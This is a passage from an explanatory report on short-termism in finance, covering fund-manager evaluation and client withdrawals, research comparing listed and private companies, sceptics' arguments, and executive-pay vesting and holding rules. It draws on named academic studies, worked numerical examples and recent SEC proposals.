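where F₁ and F₂ are the amounts before and after, R is the return, and s is how strongly clients react to it. If s is 1, the fund shrinks only by what it has lost. In the example s is 1.2, so a 15 percent loss shrinks the fund by 18 percent, to about $164 million. About $30 million of the fall is the investment loss and $6 million is withdrawals. The managers have no spare cash, so they must sell almost 4 percent of their holdings at the lowest price. This also pushes the price down a little further.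 Without the withdrawals, the asset would trade at about 77 cents.

The clients are behaving sensibly given what they know. A loss could mean that the manager was unlucky or has little skill, or that the opportunity has improved. Because the clients can't tell which, a loss lowers their opinion of the manager. If they knew that all managers were equally able, they would expect higher returns after a loss and have no reason to leave.

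Shleifer and Vishny expect some managers to sell a losing investment early, even if no client has left yet, for fear that a further fall would drive many away. Managers with a long record of good results have less to fear, because one bad year changes their clients' opinion of them less. Narayanan's theory, described earlier, similarly predicts less short-termism among experienced company managers.

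How often this matters is less clear. Shleifer and Vishny accept that clients may take time to leave, and that a manager with several different investments can often wait out a moderate loss in one of them. They expect the largest effects in extreme conditions, when many specialists have already invested everything and lose money together.

### What happens after sponsors replace a manager

If three years of returns are weak evidence of skill, replacing managers on that basis should not improve results much. Goyal and Wahal tested this in *The Selection and Termination of Investment Managers by Plan Sponsors* (2008), which covers the decisions of 3,400 sponsors between 1994 and 2003. Sponsors tended to hire managers who had recently done very well, but those managers did not beat their benchmarks afterwards. Sponsors that replaced a manager would have done about as well by keeping the old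 one.

NAPA, an American association of retirement plan advisers, gives the figures behind this comparison. Over the three years before the switch, the fired managers had beaten their benchmarks by 2.03 percent, and their replacements had beaten theirs by 11.55 percent. Over the next three years, the fired managers did better than their replacements by 1.03 percentage points. Goyal and Wahal treat this as no real difference, so the safest conclusion is that the earlier gap of more than 9 points disappeared. Switching also costs perhaps 1 to 2 percent, according to LeCompte's *Hiring and Firing Investment Managers*.

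Managers hired to invest in foreign shares were an exception, according to LeCompte's summary of a 2006 draft. They beat their benchmarks by 15.5 percent in the three years before sponsors hired them and by another 9.8 percent in the three years after. Past returns may therefore be more informative in some markets than in others.

Luck explains much of why successful managers disappoint their new clients, but managing more money may also make success harder to repeat. In related work with Jeffrey Busse, Goyal and Wahal found that top performers attracted large sums from sponsors and that their excess returns fell sharply in the following year. Large orders can move prices against the buyer, and a manager may run out of good ideas. In that case the earlier returns did reflect skill, but the money sponsors added in response helped to lower later returns.

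The follow-up by Goyal and colleagues compares the managers whom sponsors hired with those they could have hired instead, meaning managers who offered the same kind of investment in the same year. It covers 5,245 decisions by 1,336 American sponsors between 2002 and 2017. Over the next three years, the chosen managers earned 0.93 percentage points less than those passed over. The whole difference came from public pension plans, whose choices lagged by 1.17 points. Other sponsors did no better or worse than if they had picked at random.

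Personal connections also influenced these choices. Moving from the bottom quarter of past performance to the top quarter raised a manager's chance of being hired by about 29 percent. A personal connection to the sponsor raised it by about 18 percent, and by more if the connection was strong. Managers with connections did not go on to earn higher returns. Some of the poor choices may therefore have come from favouritism or a preference for familiar names, and a longer evaluation window would not correct either of these.

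A more favourable result comes from retirement plans in which employees choose from a menu of funds. According to CFA Institute's *Change Is a Good Thing (Summary)* (2019), David Blanchett, Michael Finke and James Licato examined 4,215 cases between 2010 and 2018 in which a sponsor replaced one fund on the menu with another. Over the previous three years, 86 percent of the new funds had done better than the funds they replaced. Over the next three years, 55 percent did better, a small advantage but larger than chance would explain.

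Most of the benefit came from dropping poor funds. Both the old and new funds trailed comparable benchmarks after the switch, but the old ones trailed by more. The new funds charged less on average, and low fees best explained their advantage. Fees are easier to judge than skill because a sponsor knows them in advance. These results are compatible with those of Goyal and Wahal if sponsors are fairly good at recognising high fees but poor at recognising skill.

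None of these comparisons shows whether the threat of dismissal makes managers work harder, because every manager in them faced that threat, including those who kept their jobs. The comparisons also can't show how many managers, fearing a bad review, avoided investments that would be slow to pay off.

### Showing clients the shares as well as the returns

To see whether pressure on fund managers reaches companies, Agarwal and colleagues studied an SEC rule that, from 2004, required American mutual funds to disclose their shareholdings every quarter instead of every half-year. Clients could already follow a fund's overall return, but the rule let them see its losing investments sooner. The fund industry's association opposed the rule, warning that it could encourage a short-term perspective.

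Managers had long worried about how such lists look. In a 1991 study that Agarwal and colleagues quote, a money manager said, "Nobody wants to be caught showing last quarter's disasters." The manager explained that people sell losing shares to avoid defending them to clients, even when they think the shares are worth keeping.

Agarwal and colleagues used a difference-in-differences comparison, as Kraft and colleagues did for company reports. After the rule, average citation-weighted patent filings at companies in which the affected funds owned a lot of shares fell by nearly one relative to companies in which those funds owned few. Filings in the two groups had followed similar trends before 2004.

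Mutual funds may own different kinds of companies from other investors, so some unrelated change could have caused the gap. The researchers therefore looked at companies owned by investors whose disclosures had not changed, including hedge funds and mutual funds that already reported their holdings every quarter. Ownership by these investors had a much smaller effect on innovation. The decline was larger at companies owned by younger fund managers, who have more to prove. As Stein's model predicts, it was also larger where the chief executive's wealth depended more on the share price.

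The fund managers' trades support this explanation. After the rule, the affected managers held shares for shorter periods, reacted more strongly to companies' recent performance and put less money into highly innovative companies. Their clients also became more likely to withdraw money from funds that disclosed holding shares that had lost value.

This is the most direct evidence that the way clients judge a fund manager can change what a company does. It does not show that savers lost overall, because some of the missing patents might have come from research that was not worth its cost, and a list of a fund's shares can help clients judge the manager's skill. Cohen, Coval and Pástor (2005) used such lists to predict differences of 2.4 to 4.4 percentage points a year in funds' later returns. Clients who study the lists may need fewer years to recognise a good manager, but clients who only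 look for shares that have lost money give the manager a reason to sell too soon.

### The cost of waiting longer

A longer review period reduces the chance of dismissing a skilled manager but gives a poor one more time to lose money. Suppose one manager beats the benchmark by 2 points in an average year and another trails it by 2 points. Both have excess returns with a standard deviation of 4 points. A sponsor reviews each manager once and dismisses any who is behind the benchmark.

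| Years before the review | Chance of dismissing the good manager | Chance of keeping the poor manager | Average loss from the poor manager by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 31% | 2 points |
| 3 | 19% | 19% | 6 points |
| 5 | 13% | 13% | 10 points |
| 10 | 6% | 6% | 20 points |
| 16 | 2% | 2% | 32 points |

Waiting ten years instead of three cuts the chance of either mistake from 19 to 6 percent, but a poor manager costs the plan another 14 points over the extra seven years. The best window depends on how many managers are poor, how much they lose, how much it costs to replace them and how long good investments take to pay off. The table leaves out the last factor because it uses the same average gain for a manager every year.

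Sponsors can keep the three-year review but dismiss only managers who are far behind. If the cutoff is trailing by more than 6 points, the chance of dismissing the good manager falls from 19 to about 4 percent, but the chance of keeping the poor one rises from 19 to 50 percent.

In their 2016 draft, Ma and colleagues warned that judging managers over a very long window might also let them put in less effort or copy other managers. They mention the argument that the window should match how long investors intend to stay invested. They cite an older estimate that people hold share funds for about seven years on average, more than twice the average window for managers' bonuses. For a mid-career employee, the right period could be longer still.

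Clients could also agree not to withdraw their money. Some hedge funds prevent withdrawals for one to three years, and investors in a closed-end fund can't withdraw at all, though they can sell their shares to someone else. These rules protect managers whose sound investments have fallen in price, but also managers who invested badly. Shleifer and Vishny think this is why few funds have them. In the figures they cite for 1993, closed-end funds held about $20 billion of American shares, while mutual funds that allowed withdrawals held $617 billion.

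## Listed and private companies compared, and the case against the worry

A private company's shares do not trade on a stock exchange, so its owners cannot easily sell after a weak quarter and its managers have no daily share price to worry about. The owners are also usually involved in running the business. *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2014) cites a Federal Reserve survey in which 94 percent of larger private companies in the United States had fewer than ten shareholders and 83 percent were run by their controlling shareholder. If pressure from the share price makes managers favour early profit, private companies should invest more than similar listed ones and respond more strongly to new opportunities.

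But a stock market listing changes more than the pressure on managers. It also lets a company raise money more cheaply, and it spreads the shares among owners who may not watch the managers closely. A comparison of listed and private companies measures the combined effect of these changes.

### Matching companies by size and industry

Asker and colleagues compared listed and private American companies from 2002 to 2011. Their figures for private companies came from Sageworks, a firm that collects financial statements from accountants. They matched each listed company with the private company closest in size in the same narrow industry, and rejected the match if one had at least twice the assets of the other. This left 2,595 listed companies and 1,476 private ones, with some private companies matched to more than one listed company.

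The private companies added an average of 6.8 percent of total assets a year to their fixed assets, compared with 3.7 percent for the listed ones. This could be because private owners enjoy expanding a business for its own sake, rather than because listed companies invest too little. Asker and colleagues therefore measured how investment responded to sales growth, which they took as a sign of good opportunities. When sales growth rose by 10 percentage points, private companies raised investment by about 1.2 percent of assets and listed ones by about 0.3 percent.

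Faster sales also bring in cash, which may matter more to a company that struggles to borrow. To check this, the researchers looked at 40 changes in state corporate tax rates, which alter the after-tax return on a new project. Private companies invested more after tax cuts and less after tax rises, while listed companies barely reacted. Further tests suggested that the cash companies gained or lost through their tax bills did not explain the difference.

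The best evidence that short-termism is involved comes from differences between industries. Share prices react strongly to profit news in some industries and hardly at all in others. (This reaction is m in the simplified version of Stein's model.) Where the reaction was close to zero, listed and private companies responded to opportunities about equally. Where it was stronger, listed companies responded less, while private companies responded as they did in other industries. Managers who simply wanted a quiet life would have no obvious reason to follow this pattern.

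Investors can see how much a company spends on buildings and machines, so Stein's hidden cuts are not a natural explanation. Asker and colleagues assume instead that investors don't know how much the company ought to invest. A manager can then skip a good project, report more cash, and hope investors take the cash as a sign that the business is doing well. Bebchuk and Stole's model, described earlier, predicts overinvestment when investors can see how much a company invests, so in theory short-termism could either lower or raise this spending.

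Matching removes differences in size and industry, but companies that choose to list may also differ in ways that don't appear in their accounts. Asker and colleagues therefore followed 90 companies that listed only so that existing owners could sell shares, without raising new money. After listing, these companies invested less and responded less to opportunities. Comparing each company with its own past removes differences between companies that stay constant over time. But the owners may have sold because they expected fewer opportunities, and the researchers don't claim to have shown cause and effect.

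The results also do not apply to the largest listed companies. About 71 percent of the listed companies in the matched sample came from the smallest tenth of all listed companies. The largest tenth responded to opportunities more strongly than the private companies did. Much of the public complaint about short-termism concerns these large companies.

### Tax returns and research spending

Sageworks does not report research spending separately, so Asker and colleagues could not compare it. Feldman, Kawano and colleagues (2021) were able to compare it in *Investment differences between public and private firms* because they used a representative sample of American corporate tax returns. Listed companies spent roughly 50 percent more on research, relative to their assets, than private companies with similar observable characteristics. The two groups invested similar amounts in physical capital.

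In a 2018 draft, *The Long and Short of It*, Feldman and colleagues reweighted the data to make listed and private companies comparable, giving a private company more weight if it resembled the typical listed one. This method can't adjust for differences that tax returns don't show. For instance, a company with many research ideas may list because it needs the money. The draft also followed companies that changed status, and found that they devoted more of their investment to research after listing and less after going private. But a company may list just when it is about to expand its research.

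The results count against the simple claim that listed companies neglect research. They are compatible with some short-termism, though, because cheaper capital could raise research spending by more than short-term pressure lowers it. Suppose a private company spends 10 on research but would spend 17 if it could raise money as cheaply as a listed one. If the pressure of being listed then cuts this to 15, the listed company spends 50 percent more than the private one but 2 less than its shareholders would want. Kawano, Patel and Rao (2018), in *Do Public and Private Firms Invest Differently?*, conclude that making it harder for companies to raise money on public markets may reduce American research.

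The disagreement about physical capital is harder to explain, because the missing research data cannot account for it. Asker and colleagues found a gap between listed and private companies of about 3 percent of assets a year, while Feldman and colleagues found almost none. The two teams used different records and ways of making companies comparable. Until someone reconciles their results, the pattern across industries is better evidence of short-termism than the average gap.

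A study of one industry shows how much access to money can matter. Gilje and Taillard (2016), in *Do Private Firms Invest Differently than Public Firms?*, examined 74,670 American natural gas projects and found that private companies responded less than listed ones to new opportunities. When an opportunity needed a lot of capital, private companies sold the projects to listed companies instead of drilling more. Asker and colleagues reply that share prices in this industry react relatively little to profit news, so their theory implies little short-termism there. Both explanations may be right, since a listing can help most where projects are expensive but do the most harm when investors watch profits closely.

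### Companies that nearly listed

Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, compared companies at the same stage of life, all of which had filed with the SEC to list their shares. Some went ahead, while others withdrew and stayed private. A direct comparison could still mislead, because weaker companies may be more likely to withdraw. Bernstein therefore used swings in the NASDAQ, an American stock index with many technology companies, during the two months after each filing.

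Suppose two similar companies file to go public in the same year, one in March and one in June, and share prices fall in July. The June company is more likely to withdraw for a reason unrelated to its research. If many companies like the June one later produce different patents from those that listed, the listing is the likely cause. The method assumes that a two-month market swing affects patents over the next five years only by changing which companies list. As a check, Bernstein looked at market swings outside the filing period, which could not affect the decision to list, and found no link with later innovation.

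Listing reduced the novelty of a company's own patents by about 40 percent, measured by how often later patents cited them, but did not change the number of patents. Important inventors became more likely to leave, and those who stayed produced less valuable work, though the listed companies also attracted new inventors.

Listed companies also bought more companies, and the patents they acquired this way made up almost a third of their total over the five years after listing. These patents were of higher quality than those the listed companies produced themselves, so the 40 percent fall does not measure the change in their overall innovation. A listed company might sensibly let start-ups take the early risks and then buy the successful ones, which a private company without much cash can't do.

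Bernstein considers three explanations. Managers of listed companies may avoid risky research because a failure could hurt their careers, private companies may do too much research, or listing may give companies the money to turn existing inventions into products. He found some support for the career explanation. The 40 percent figure applies best to companies whose decision to list depended on the market, and may not hold for those that would have listed anyway.

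### Forty years of warnings

Critics often claim that short-termism damages the whole American economy, and the sceptics' best evidence is against this broader claim. In *Looking for the Economy-Wide Effects of Stock Market Short-Termism* (2021), Roe accepts that American companies have been investing less in equipment and other tangible assets since the late 1970s, and buying back more shares. But he finds that investment has not fallen faster in the United States than in Europe and Japan, as it should have if the stock market were to blame. Large companies in Europe and Japan depend less on stock markets, and activist shareholders have less influence there.

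Roe reports in *Stock Market Short-Termism's Impact* that rich countries without American-style stock markets invest no more in capital equipment than the United States does. He also finds that American companies are not running out of cash, despite share buybacks, and that their research spending is rising faster than the economy. This leaves Roe with the much less alarming question of whether research spending is rising fast enough.

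Kaplan (2018), in *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?*, makes a similar argument about profits. A company that sacrifices its future for this year's profit should eventually earn less. Critics have accused companies of doing this for at least forty years, including the Harvard scholars Robert Hayes and William Abernathy, whom a Chicago Booth article quotes from the early 1980s. Enough time has passed for the damage they worried about to appear, but Kaplan finds no erosion of profits. If companies became short-termist only recently, the damage could still lie ahead, but then the early critics were wrong.

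Share prices provide another argument. If investors expected companies to run short of good products, they should pay less for each dollar of current profit. Investors also put high values on some companies with no profits, which would be odd if they cared only about the next quarter.

These arguments are strong evidence against a severe and worsening problem, but weaker evidence against a steady, moderate one. In Stein's model, a company borrows from next year's profits every year and pays for what it borrowed the year before. Its profits are permanently lower than they could be, but they need not fall over time.

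Rising totals can hide a loss in the same way. If research spending starts at 100 and grows by 5 percent a year, it reaches about 265 after twenty years. If short-term pressure keeps it 4 percent below that level throughout, it starts at 96 and reaches about 255. Spending grows at the same rate in both cases, so the trend doesn't show the loss. Terry estimates that short-term pressure lowers economic growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, which would leave the economy about 2 percent smaller after forty years. That is a large sum of money, but it could easily go unnoticed in a comparison with Europe or Japan because countries differ in so many other ways.

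High share prices do not show what companies gave up either. In Terry's model, short-term pressure raises the average company's value while the public loses. Companies without profits are also a poor test, because Stein's model predicts little pressure on their managers, as with the young biotechnology firm mentioned earlier.

Some researchers dispute the sceptics' reading of share prices. *Are US Firms and Markets Becoming more short term oriented* reports that investors discounted the future earnings of American listed companies more and more heavily between 1980 and 2013. It also cites a survey by James Poterba and Lawrence Summers (1995), in which companies demanded higher returns from new projects than their cost of capital justified. Discount rates inferred from share prices are suggestive evidence at best, because they depend on what investors expected companies to earn, which is hard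 to measure.

*Making the Numbers?* (Rahmandad and colleagues, 2018) offers a reason why aggressive earnings management could be common while disasters are rare. In its model, a company above a certain threshold can do this with few long-term consequences, but the same behaviour below the threshold can start a self-reinforcing decline. Average profits across the economy would then be a poor guide to the condition of companies close to the threshold.

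### When a short horizon suits the owners

Other sceptics accept that companies prefer quick projects but deny that this hurts their owners. *A Theory of Efficient Short-Termism* (2016), on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, argues that quick projects let a company see how well a manager did before deciding whether to give them another. Managers like running projects, and a slow one lets them get a second before the results of the first are known. If the company insists on quick projects, managers who have only a bad one may not ask for money at all.

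The two projects from the first section, a quick one worth 10 and a slow one worth 30, illustrate this. Suppose the company must later decide whether to give the manager a second project, which gains 50 under a good manager and loses 50 under a poor one. Half of all managers are poor. After the slow project, the company still doesn't know whether the manager is good, so the second project is worth zero on average and the total is 30. If the quick project reveals the manager's ability, the company funds only good managers and gains 25 on average, for a total of 35, so the owners should choose the quick project.

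This conclusion depends on how accurate early results are. If they identify a manager correctly only 80 percent of the time, the second project is worth 15 on average and the total falls to 25, so the slow project is again the better choice. In this example, early results must be right more than 90 percent of the time to justify the quick project. As the previous section showed for fund managers, a few years of results can be far less accurate than that, although a company can watch its own managers more closely than a pension plan can watch an investment firm.

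In Thakor's theory, managers can take more for themselves from long projects. Owners may therefore choose a short project even when a long one has a higher net present value, according to the Society for Financial Studies' *Paper Spotlight*. Suppose the long project is worth 30 but the manager can claim 22 of it. The owners would get only 8, so they do better with a short project worth 10. The company then looks short-termist even though its managers would prefer the long project. The owners gain, but they and the manager together are 20 worse off.

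In Hackbarth, Rivera and Wong's model, described earlier, shareholders favour the present because they share later gains with lenders. The published paper, *Optimal Short-Termism* (2021), adds that impatient shareholders should want more short-termism. But debt is unlikely to explain the gap that Asker and colleagues found, because their private companies had more debt than the listed ones. If debt were the cause, the private companies should have favoured the present more.

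### Whether investors punish research cuts

If cutting research to meet a target harms a company, alert investors should mark down its shares. Tong and Zhang (2024), in *Do Capital Markets Punish Managerial Myopia?*, tested this with American data from 1996 to 2017. They selected companies whose profit before research costs and tax had fallen by so little that cutting research by 20 percent or less could make up the difference. In 825 cases the company cut research and matched or beat the previous year's profit, while in 1,753 cases it did not cut research and fell short.

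Over the five days around the earnings announcement, shares in the companies that fell short rose by an average of 0.5 percent, while shares in the companies that had cut research fell by 0.8 percent. The penalty for cutting research appeared only at companies with more institutional investors who actively choose shares. There was no penalty at companies whose shares were worth no more than their book value, which Tong and Zhang treat as a sign of earlier overinvestment. This suggests that investors can tell some useful cuts from harmful ones.

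These results make it puzzling that managers cut research at all. Tong and Zhang suggest that pay is the reason. In a smaller sample of 375 cases, pay grew by about 15 percentage points more for chief executives who had cut research than for those who had not, and the difference came from their bonuses. A board that pays for reported profit may therefore cause short-termism even if the stock market does not.

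However, investors do not seem to have recognised the full problem immediately. Over the following year, shares in the companies that had cut research returned about 8 percentage points less than the others, after adjusting for company size and other differences. If investors had priced in all the damage in the first five days, there should have been no gap. These companies also earned less on their assets. Some managers may have cut research because they privately knew the business was weakening. That would explain the poor results even if the cuts did not cause them. Tong and Zhang accept that they could not control for everything.

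Earlier studies found a slower reaction. Bhojraj and colleagues (2009) found that companies that beat their targets with low-quality earnings gained at first and lagged later. Tong and Zhang object that this measure of quality could count a company as short-termist even if it had raised research spending by 8 percent, if the typical company had raised it by more. Nikolov (2016) describes a similar pattern in work by Natalie Mizik, where investors were fooled at first and the companies did significantly worse later. The speed of the reaction matters because a manager who plans to sell shares next week can gain even if investors are fooled only until then.

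### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The two sides make different predictions about the projects that companies take on or give up.

| Observation | If managers give up good projects | If pressure mainly prevents waste |
|---|---|---|
| Return on the least profitable projects that listed companies accept | Well above the shareholders' discount rate | Close to the discount rate |
| Dropped projects that another company takes over | Often succeed | Usually fail |
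| Long-run performance after a company goes private | Improves | Stays the same or gets worse |

Asker and colleagues cite a study by Bharath, Dittmar and Sivadasan (2014), which found no productivity gains at American manufacturers after they went private. This supports the sceptics' view, but buyers often finance such deals with a lot of debt, which may itself create short-term pressure.

The most useful evidence is probably the return estimates that many companies make before deciding whether to fund a project. A researcher with access to those estimates could compare the projects managers rejected when they were about to miss a target with those they rejected in ordinary quarters. If pressure to meet targets makes managers give up good projects, the ones they rejected close to a miss should have had higher expected returns.

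## Making executives wait longer for their shares

If executives favour early profit because they will soon sell shares, boards can make them wait. Stein's model gives a rough idea of the possible effect. With the figures from the first section, a manager who sells a quarter of their shares each year turns down hidden one-year investments that return less than 120 percent. For a manager who sells a tenth, the threshold falls to about 47 percent, and one who sells none accepts anything above the shareholders' 10 percent.

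### How long American executives wait now

Gopalan, Milbourn and colleagues (2014), in *Duration of Executive Compensation*, measured the wait using pay duration, the average vesting period of everything in an executive's pay, weighted by value. Suppose a chief executive receives $2 million in salary, a $2 million bonus and $6 million in shares that all vest after three years. Salary and bonus involve no wait, so pay duration is 0.6 × 3, or 1.8 years. If a third of the shares vest each year instead, it falls to 1.2 years. Full vesting usually takes three to five years, which would give this package a pay duration of between 1.2 and 3 years, so the average dollar arrives much sooner than the final vesting date suggests.

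Pay duration was longer at companies with more growth opportunities, more long-term assets and more research, so boards already seem to partly match the wait to the business. An earlier draft, *The Optimal Duration of Executive Compensation* (2012), found that companies with short pay durations had higher abnormal accruals, meaning that their reported profit exceeded their cash flow by more than expected. This fits the worry about short-termism, but boards choose the duration, and companies that choose to pay executives sooner may also be more inclined to report profit aggressively.

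### Separating vesting from selling

Boards usually let executives sell shares as soon as they vest. In *Paying for Long-Term Performance*, Bebchuk and Fried (2009) argue that executives should have to hold their shares for a further fixed period after vesting, perhaps ten years. Executives should earn each year's shares by working that year, and should keep them even after leaving the company. The holding period would save the company money, because it would not have to keep granting new shares to replace those the executives had sold.

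Some reformers would rather make executives hold their shares until they retire. Bebchuk and Fried object that this gives executives a reason to retire. A chief executive who privately knows that the shares are overpriced can resign in order to sell them, and the temptation is greatest for those with the most shares, often built up through years of success. An executive who plans to leave next year also has little reason to care about the years after that. The American government created a similar problem after the 2008 financial crisis, when it barred executives of rescued companies from selling certain shares until the company had repaid its aid. This gave them a personal reason to repay quickly, even if doing so left the company short of capital.

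If each grant of shares has a fixed date after which it can be sold, executives cannot sell any sooner by resigning. Executives who receive shares every year also hold some that they cannot sell for many years, so their incentives in their last year are much like those in any other year.

The later list of recommendations in Bebchuk and Fried's *Principles for Tying Equity Compensation to Long-Term Performance* adds a limit on total sales. Each grant would become saleable gradually, starting some time after it vests. An executive could sell no more than a set percentage of their saleable shares in any year, including for some years after retirement. The annual limit matters for someone like James McCann of 1-800-Flowers.com, who could otherwise sell his $236 million of vested shares and options at any time. If the limit were 10 percent of the remaining shares a year, an executive who received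 no more grants would still hold almost half of them after seven years. Both limits would exempt sales made to pay the tax due when shares vest.

These rules do not work if the executive can pass the risk to someone else. For example, a retired executive could buy a contract that pays out when the share price falls. Bebchuk and Fried therefore want companies to ban such hedging, keep the shares in an account the executive cannot access, and ask for a sworn statement before releasing them.

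### An account that moves between cash and shares

A long wait does not keep an executive's incentives at the right strength. After a sharp fall in the share price, options may be almost worthless and shares may be too small a part of the executive's wealth to matter. Boards often respond by granting more shares or lowering the exercise price of the options, which rewards executives for the fall.

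*Dynamic CEO Compensation* (Edmans, Gabaix and colleagues, 2012) proposes an account that holds the executive's future pay, partly in cash and partly in the company's shares. The account uses cash to buy shares when the share price falls, and can sell some when it rises.

In their example, a chief executive with $10 million of pay can give up a week's holiday to work on a project that would raise the company's value by 10 percent. The holiday is worth 6 percent of pay, or $600,000. If the executive holds $6 million in shares, doing the work brings a gain of $600,000, just enough to make up for the lost holiday. If the share price halves, the shares are worth $3 million and total pay falls to $7 million. The holiday is now worth $420,000, but the work would bring the executive only $300,000. The account therefore uses $1.2 million of its cash to buy shares, which raises the shareholding to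 $4.2 million and the gain from working to $420,000, the value of the holiday.

The table follows the account a little further than their example does, to a full recovery in the price.

| | Shares | Cash | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $6.0m | $4.0m | $10.0m |
| The share price halves | $3.0m | $4.0m | $7.0m |
| The account buys shares | $4.2m | $2.8m | $7.0m |
| The share price doubles | $8.4m | $2.8m | $11.2m |
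| The account sells shares | $6.72m | $4.48m | $11.2m |

The executive gets no free shares after the fall and takes on more risk. If the price halved again instead of recovering, the account would be worth $4.9 million, compared with $5.5 million if no extra shares had been bought.

The recovery in the table also shows a possible weakness. The share price ends where it began, but the account has gained $1.2 million by buying at the bottom. An executive who could push the price down for a few weeks before the account bought shares would profit. This is a real risk, as Bebchuk and Fried cite studies which found that companies release more bad news and less good news just before granting options.

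The account pays out only a percentage of its balance each year, and continues to do so after the executive retires. In the model, a retired executive's income has to depend on the company only because managers can act short-sightedly and damage future results before they leave. Money from selling shares also stays in the account at first, so an executive who inflates the price cannot take the gain out immediately. If the price drops again, the cash goes back into shares.

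How long executives should wait for their shares depends on how long their decisions take to show effects. Management Innovation eXchange's *Hacking Executive Compensation with Dynamic Incentive Accounts* suggests seven years or more for a drug company with many products in development, and less for a maker of basic chemicals. It also suggests that a cautious board could start with a quarter of the chief executive's pay, or do without an account and pay more in shares and less in cash in the year after a fall in the share price.

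### Shareholder votes that narrowly passed

Companies that choose long-term pay may differ from others in many ways, so Flammer and Bansal (2017), in *Does a Long-Term Orientation Create Value?*, compared companies where shareholder proposals for long-term executive pay narrowly passed with companies where they narrowly failed. A company where 51 percent voted in favour should be much like one where 49 percent did. This is a regression discontinuity like Terry's, but a close vote is much harder to manipulate than a company's profit.

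Companies that narrowly passed a proposal rose in value compared with those that narrowly rejected one. Their operating profits also increased, though only after two years, and they invested more in innovation and in relations with employees, customers and other stakeholders. We would expect this delay if managers had taken on slower projects. The results conflict with Terry's estimate that short-term pressure raises the average company's value, since the pay approved in these votes should weaken that pressure, yet it raised value.

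The comparison applies to companies where someone put forward a proposal and about half of the votes supported it. Shareholders there were probably less content with executives' pay than at a typical company, and boards that already paid executives for long-term performance were unlikely to face such a vote. The estimate also depends mainly on close votes, which are only some of those held, and managers may still be able to tip a few of them by lobbying large shareholders.

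Most such votes in the United States are advisory. A board can ignore a proposal that passes or adopt one that fails, so the measured effect would be smaller than the effect of actually changing the pay. But investors may have welcomed a narrow win partly as a sign that shareholders would stand up to management, which would make the measured effect larger. "Long-term pay" here covers restricted shares, restricted options and long-term incentive plans. The results are good evidence that more of this pay helped these companies, but they don't show whether a ten-year wait is better than a five-year one.

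Future researchers may have fewer of these votes to study. In September 2026, the SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026) proposed dropping the federal rule on shareholder proposals and leaving the matter to state law and companies' own rules.

### What the wait costs

Shares that executives cannot yet sell are worth less to them than they cost the company, partly because executives value later pay less and partly because the shares are risky. An outside investor can spread money over hundreds of companies, but an executive may have most of their wealth in one. Suppose an executive has $500,000 in savings and receives shares that will end up worth either $3.2 million or $800,000, with equal chances. The shares are worth $2 million on average, but only about $1.7 million to an executive cautious enough to be indifferent to a coin toss that would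 either double or halve their wealth. The company would have to add about $270,000 in cash to make the package as attractive as $2 million in cash.

Bebchuk and Fried play down this drawback. They note that only about 30 percent of the movement in a company's share price comes from the company itself, and the rest comes from its industry and the market. An executive paid in shares therefore already bears a great deal of risk unrelated to their own work, and a successor's mistakes add more risk of that kind. This is a fair answer to the complaint that the wait is unjust, but a longer wait still means more uncertainty. In the model by Edmans, Gabaix and colleagues, preventing short-termism exposes the executive to more risk, and the company has to raise pay to compensate. They conclude that a longer wait does not always make a contract more efficient.

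Longer vesting should also make executives less likely to leave, since Jochem and colleagues found that early vesting made chief executives more likely to do so. If an executive receives $2 million in shares a year and each grant vests after three years, about $6 million is unvested at any time. With a ten-year vesting period, it would be about $20 million, and a rival would have to offer a great deal to make up for the loss. That helps a company keep a good manager, but it may also keep one who has lost interest in the job.

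Longer vesting could increase the short-term pressure it was supposed to relieve. If executives lose their unvested shares on dismissal, and the board dismisses people for weak early results, an executive with $20 million unvested has far more to lose from one bad year. Some contracts instead release all the shares when the executive leaves, which brings back the temptation to resign while the price is high. A holding period after vesting avoids both problems, because executives who leave keep their shares but cannot sell them until the period ends.

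Executives who wait longer for their shares still have a reason to want a high price when the wait ends. The investment cuts around vesting dates, described earlier, followed waits of several years. Bebchuk and Fried suggest basing the payout on the average share price over a long period. Suppose an executive with 100,000 shares to sell can push up the price by $5 for one month. Selling them all that month would add $500,000 to the payout, while using the average price over a year would add only about $42,000. Bebchuk and Fried also suggest that executives announce sales in advance, or that the company sell the shares on a schedule fixed when it grants them. A fixed schedule stops executives from choosing to sell when they know bad news is coming. But they also know years ahead when a high price will benefit them, so the schedule works best when combined with averaging.

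### Practice in Britain and the United States

Britain has gone further than the United States in setting a general standard. The 2024 edition of the UK Corporate Governance Code recommends that long-term share awards have a total vesting and holding period of at least five years, and that executives be allowed to sell the shares in stages. A common arrangement is three years of vesting followed by two years of holding. The Code also recommends that companies have a policy on the shares directors must keep after they leave. Companies can depart from the Code if they explain why.

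American boards mostly decide for themselves how long executives must wait for their shares. Many require executives to own shares worth a multiple of their salary, but salary is a small part of most chief executives' pay, so the requirement is often easy to meet. For example, a chief executive with a $1 million salary who must own five times that amount needs $5 million in shares, a small fraction of what the average chief executive in the vesting research already held.

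Some American companies had stricter rules when Bebchuk and Fried wrote in 2009. Citigroup's senior managers had to keep 75 percent of the shares they received until they left their posts or reached 65. Exxon Mobil made executives hold half of each grant for ten years or until retirement, whichever came later. When Warren Buffett invested in the bank Goldman Sachs, he required its top executives to wait up to three years after leaving before they could sell. Other companies with such a rule tended to choose shorter periods, such as six months at the food company ConAgra and a year at the medical equipment maker Becton Dickinson. Bebchuk and Fried consider these too short and think two years after retirement would be enough.

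### Whether researchers would lose the vesting data

Much of the evidence on vesting depends on the details that American companies must disclose about each grant. On 13 November 2026, the SEC proposed cutting back its pay disclosure rules. The largest definite loss would be in the number of people covered. Most companies would report pay for only the chief executive and the finance chief, instead of five people, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Requirements* (2026). Research on chief executives could continue, but comparing them with the rest of the management team would become much harder.

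The SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026) would keep the vesting records but replace the present tables with three new ones. One would track each share award from the year of the grant until it vests or the executive loses it, showing the amount vested each year. Investors had complained that the present tables make awards difficult to track this way, so the new data could be better for some purposes. The reform would also require machine-readable data, which should help anyone studying thousands of companies.

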